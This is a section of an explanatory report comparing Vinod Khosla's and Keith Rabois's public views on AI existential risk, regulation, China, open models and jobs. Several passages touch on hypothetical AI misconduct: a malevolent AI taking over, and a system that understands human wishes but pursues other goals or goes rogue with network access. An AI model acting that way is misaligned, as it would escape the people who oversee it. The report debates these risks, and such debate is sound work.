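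## How Vinod Khosla's stated views compare

Vinod Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and started Khosla Ventures in 2004. He has said much more about AI risk than Rabois has. His best-known and most dismissive remark came at a Fortune conference on December 12, 2023, when he said the risk of sentient AI killing people was "sort of not worthy of a conversation". According to Robison, he thought it about as likely as an asteroid destroying humanity and said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher.

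Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had returned to OpenAI, in which Khosla's firm had a stake, after the board fired him. Khosla blamed the firing on "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion". He didn't name the religion, but he probably meant effective altruism, since two of those directors had ties to the movement. His complaint differs from the one Rabois made about Anthropic because it suggests that the directors sincerely held their beliefs.

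Taken literally, the asteroid comparison implies a tiny risk. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. The typical researcher in the 2022 survey gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance, which is 50,000 times as high. Khosla probably only meant that the risk is remote. But governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, so even by his own comparison AI risk deserves some conversation.

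### How his view has shifted

Khosla played down the risk well before his firm invested in OpenAI. When a member of the public asked him in December 2015 about Elon Musk's claim that AI was humankind's "biggest existential threat", he said he worried more about gene editing in embryos (Fortune, 2015). So his scepticism can't have come from his stake in OpenAI, just as Amodei's fears can't have come from owning part of Anthropic.

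He sounded more worried in October 2024. In "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?", a 13,000-word Khosla Ventures essay, he wrote that a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" was probably the most significant threat AI posed and one "we must take seriously". Elsewhere he called the same risk small and repeated the asteroid comparison. He also said repeatedly that losing the AI race to China would be worse, so these passages are consistent only if he was ranking just the dangers of AI acting on its own.

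In *AI*, a set of slides from May 2025, Khosla was ruder about the people who worry, calling "doomtalk" a "first-world luxury of ivy-league academics". He also proposed to "overfund" safety, as long as this didn't stop progress.

In June 2026 the podcaster Sam Harris suggested that Khosla wasn't very concerned about alignment. "I wouldn't say I'm not concerned," Khosla replied, in Making Sense's *When Robots Take Over* (2026). He said "I won't dismiss that" about an AI deciding to take over the planet, but he was much more concerned about powerful AI in the hands of Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping.

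Since 2023, Khosla's tone has changed more than his ranking of the dangers. He accepted that the risk existed even when he called it hardly worth discussing, and by 2026 he said he wouldn't dismiss it. Throughout, he called hostile governments, especially China's, the greater danger. He made all these statements before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

### Khosla's case against the doomers

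Khosla accepts most of the first step in the argument for existential risk. He told Harris that within ten years AI would be able to do almost anything economically valuable, and he talked about a time when AI is better than the human brain "in almost every function". In his slides, he predicts that AI will eventually do most science. He disagrees with doomers about whether people can control such a system.

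Khosla argues that AI is either powerful enough to understand and follow our directions or it isn't, so the idea of a very capable AI that misunderstands us makes no sense. This is a good reply to the worry that a brilliant machine would take every order too literally. But most alignment researchers worry about a system that understands what people want and pursues something else, much as an embezzler understands the company's rules but breaks them. Khosla partly concedes this when he adds that a "fully independent AI" might pose larger risks.

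He also expects there to be many AIs and thinks they are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once. Having many AIs would help if the others could notice and stop one that went rogue. However, companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may share flaws. One system with access to the right laboratory or network could also do great harm before the others reacted.

Khosla cites interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and training methods that use human feedback as evidence that researchers are solving the control problem. He also cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who proposes building AI that is unsure of its goals and so keeps seeking human approval. Russell is an odd person to cite for this argument because he signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. He thinks safe AI is possible,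 but that doesn't mean he thinks the companies are on course to build it.

In his moral argument, Khosla asks whether people should worry about the "remote possibility" of AI killing six million people or the certainty that six million children die every year, many for want of basic care that AI doctors could provide almost free. The child-death figure comes from research that was already about twenty years old, and child deaths have fallen a lot since. The comparison also greatly understates the possible toll of an AI disaster. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a 0.075% chance of it amounts to six million expected deaths. At 5%, the expected toll is 400 million, or nearly 67 years of child deaths at Khosla's rate.

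Saving those children probably doesn't require superintelligence either. A country could put today's models into clinics everywhere while holding back development of much stronger ones. Khosla's argument works well against people who want to get rid of AI, but much less well against those who want to slow the development of frontier models.

### China and open models

Harris challenged Khosla's ranking, saying that Khosla probably wouldn't worry about China winning if there were a reasonable chance that America and China were racing towards a cliff. Harris concluded that Khosla must think the existential risk is very unlikely, and Khosla agreed.

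Whether racing is a good bet depends partly on how much worse extinction would be than Chinese domination. Suppose it is ten times as bad, a ratio many people would call far too low. If racing cuts the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points, it is still a bad bet if it adds more than two points to the chance of extinction. Khosla has given no such figures, so nobody else can check the estimate behind his confidence that falling behind is the greatest danger.

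He rejects treaties because nobody can verify how a country uses AI. He is right about use, which can happen on any server. But a treaty could limit training instead, and training the strongest models takes enormous data centers full of specialised chips. Verifying that wouldn't be hopeless, though it would be imperfect, because inspectors might miss some data centers and China might cheat.

Khosla's fear of China also makes him want to restrict the open release of American AI models. In November 2023, on stage with Newcomer, he warned against open-source AI projects, which publish models for anyone to download. In March 2024 he argued about this with Marc Andreessen on X, and compared building advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, which no government would have run in public. That May, according to OODA Loop, he called for locking down the leading models in a talk to congressional staff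 and policy experts at the Capitol.

This separates him from accelerationists who want everyone to have the technology. It would also benefit OpenAI, which mainly sells access to models it keeps closed, so he is open to the same suspicion of regulatory capture that Sacks raised about Anthropic. It is also hard to reconcile with his hope that many competing AIs will keep each other in check, because locking down the best models would leave them in fewer hands.

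### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by helping to make biological weapons, and to take precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported the bill.

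Khosla opposed the bill. At a TechCrunch conference the month after the veto, he called Wiener "clueless" about AI's national security dangers and said a state legislator lacked the expertise to handle global risks, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*. Wiener called this arrogant and said he had worked on the bill with experts such as Hinton.

Khosla has a reasonable point that national security is a job for the federal government. But parts of the bill were close to what he wanted. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists among its requirements a duty to protect models from unauthorized access, which should appeal to anyone who fears that China will steal them. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and in his essay that October Khosla wrote that off switches "should be required" after appropriate research and testing.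 In his 2025 slides he wrote "regulate when ready", but he didn't explain how to tell when that is.

### Jobs

Khosla's forecasts about work have changed much faster than his views on extinction. In October 2024 he estimated that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, or 64% of all work, within 25 years. Seven months later he gave about the same share for 2030 in his slides. Fortune's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026) reported his forecast as 80% of all jobs by 2030.

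Khosla distinguishes between what AI can do and what societies allow it to do. He told Harris that if efficiency were the only consideration, half of Americans would be unemployed or underemployed by about 2035. He thinks the most likely result is far fewer corporate jobs and 50 million more "micro entrepreneurs", such as bakers and wood carvers, whose customers will pay extra because a person did the work. Medical advice, tutoring and legal help would be nearly free.

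Khosla worries that voters will stop AI before any of this happens. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, a June 2026 op-ed, he warned that a democracy with mass underemployment might decide that "capitalism itself is the problem". When Musk predicted that money wouldn't matter by 2036, Khosla added the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Fortune, 2026). So he wants to redistribute the gains from AI partly to keep voters from stopping it.

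Rabois expects "job substitution" without job elimination. Yet in *Keith Rabois and Eric Newcomer's Heated Conversation on Tech, Trump, and Tariffs*, he imagined software good enough that the finance chief of a public company might have "almost no colleagues". These views are compatible if the displaced colleagues all find other work, as Rabois seems to assume. Khosla thinks that assumption held for earlier machines, which people still had to use, but fails once AI is better than people at nearly everything.

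### The joint interview of January 2026

Khosla and Rabois discussed AI almost entirely as an investment in *Vinod Khosla and Keith Rabois on Building and Investing in Enduring Companies* (2026), an episode of the podcast Uncapped with Jack Altman. Altman is an investor and Sam Altman's brother. Rabois said that if he hadn't rejoined Khosla's firm, he would either have missed the AI wave or been reckless. More than 30 of the firm's startups were building an AI worker, such as an AI oncologist or chip designer. About three years earlier, the firm had decided to make few investments in "co-pilots", which assist a human worker, on the grounds that "humans get in the way".

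That preference is relevant to safety, though neither man treated it that way. A human who checks each step slows the work down but also catches mistakes. Rabois doesn't apply the preference strictly. A few weeks later, he described Rogo, one of his investments, as a co-pilot for investment bankers in the short term.

They also talked about loyalty. The firm had backed no competitor of OpenAI, and was willing to use its audience to help its companies when it thought they were right. One of them, evidently Khosla, recalled that after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, he was the first to offer to fund whatever Altman did next. This kind of loyalty may have influenced Rabois's post about Anthropic three months earlier, though he could also have believed everything he wrote.

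Uncapped with Jack Altman's *Vinod Khosla and Keith Rabois from Khosla Ventures* (2026) does not seem to cover extinction. Of its 12 chapters, two are on AI companies and two are on politics, but none is on AI risk. Khosla and Rabois said they rarely disagreed much about founders or how to run the firm, and they showed no disagreement about AI when discussing what to fund.

### Comparing the two investors

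| Question | Rabois | Khosla |
|---|---|---|
| Is extinction a serious possibility? | AI takeover "wasn't a serious concern" (2025); no statement found on extinction itself | Unlikely, but he won't dismiss it (2026) |
| Are those who warn sincere? | Doubts that Anthropic is (2025) | No direct statement found; calls them misguided and out of touch |
| Should the state regulate AI? | Wants limits on investment in Chinese AI and on chip exports; no statement found on safety rules for American labs | Opposed SB 1047; would require off switches once tested and lock down leading models |
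| Is China the greater danger? | Makes beating China a priority, without an explicit comparison | Yes, by a wide margin |
| What happens to jobs? | People move to other work | Up to half unemployed or underemployed by about 2035 |

Rabois and Khosla differ on existential risk mainly in how much reasoning they give. Both want America to move fast and stay ahead of China, and neither thinks the danger of losing control of AI justifies slowing down. Khosla supported Kamala Harris in 2024, so his agreement with Rabois doesn't come from party loyalty. He told Fortune in March 2026 that he supports the Trump administration's aggressive push into AI.

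Khosla and Rabois disagree about jobs, and probably about safety research too. Khosla wants governments to spend heavily on safety research, whereas Rabois called AI safety a "canard", even though he admires startups that study why models behave as they do. If Khosla is right about jobs, Rabois is also underestimating how strange the next decade will be, and should be less sure that the people who worry about controlling AI are wrong.

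Khosla's longer case is easier to criticise because he has given his reasons, and some of them are weak. Rabois may have better reasons that he has never published, or he may have none. Khosla publicly disavowed Rabois's remarks on immigration enforcement in January 2026, so neither man speaks for the other, and Khosla's essay can't fill the gaps in what Rabois has said.
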